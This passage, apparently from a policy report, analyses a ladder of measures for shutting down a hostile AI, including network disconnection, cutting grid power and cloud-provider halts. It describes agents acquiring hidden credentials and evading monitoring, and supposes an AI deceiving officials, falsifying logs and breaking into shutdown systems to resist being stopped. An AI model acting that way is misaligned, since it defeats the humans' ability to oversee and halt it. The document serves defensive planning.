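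| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, the building's operator | One missed connection may be enough for the AI, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested | Everyone behind those connections loses service |
| 6. Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the AI uses computers outside the United States | Everyone in the building loses service when the backup runs out |

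There is evidence for some of these failures. Colgan and colleagues report that AI agents have already acquired and used credentials and accounts unknown to their operators. They also see signs that agents in testing may be able to evade monitoring.

Each step of a ladder is a fallback for the ones before it, but Colgan and colleagues point out that the steps' failures are not independent, since a capable AI would try to cause them. It could deceive the people who might order a shutdown, falsify the logs they rely on, and break into the systems that would carry out the order. If each of the first five steps had an independent 20 percent chance of failing, all five would fail together only about once in 3,000 attempts. Even a 5 percent chance that the AI could defeat all five with one stolen administrator's account would make complete failure more than 150 times as likely.

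Even without any deception, the authorities may not agree quickly enough that the AI is out of control, so working shutdown tools could go unused.

### Cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues call cutting grid power a weak backstop at best. They found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it fast enough. Officials would also have to know which building the AI was in, and if it was running in several, cutting power to one might stop only a few copies.

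Data centers are designed to keep running when they lose grid power. Batteries take over at once, and generators start soon afterward. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. A site with fuel for 24 hours would keep the AI and the other tenants' services running for another day, and then they would all stop at the same time.

To stop the machines sooner, someone must also switch off the backup supply, which generally requires the building's operator or people with access to the building. An operator willing to help could use more precise physical controls inside the data center, such as disconnecting one server. Cutting grid power is therefore most relevant when the operator refuses to help, which is also when the backup supply is most likely to keep the machines running.

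### The cloud provider's place on the ladder

Colgan and colleagues mention the cloud provider only at the second step, where it disconnects the AI or revokes its credentials. In a full selective halt, the provider goes further by freezing the whole account, including any credentials nobody knew about, and stopping the account's machines.

A selective halt belongs between revoking credentials and shutting down the facility. The provider can stop a copy on its own hardware without controlling the model, so a halt can work even when the developer can't stop the copy. If the hostile AI is confined to one account, the provider should usually act before the developer withdraws the model from everyone. If the hostile AI is an agent calling a model that runs elsewhere, the developer may be able to stop it more completely by suspending the agent's access to the model.

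The provider can stop a single VM only if it runs the control plane. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, the firm leases capacity in a colocation data center, a building whose operator rents out space, power and network connections. Customers there often bring their own servers, in which case the operator has no hypervisor through which to stop one VM. It may still be able to disconnect the firm's racks without cutting off other customers.

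Officials who suspect a workload in a shared cloud should therefore call the provider before contacting the building's operator or the utility. If the provider agrees, it can use its contract to start a halt within minutes. Officials should start preparing a court application at the same time, so that they don't lose hours writing one if the provider refuses.
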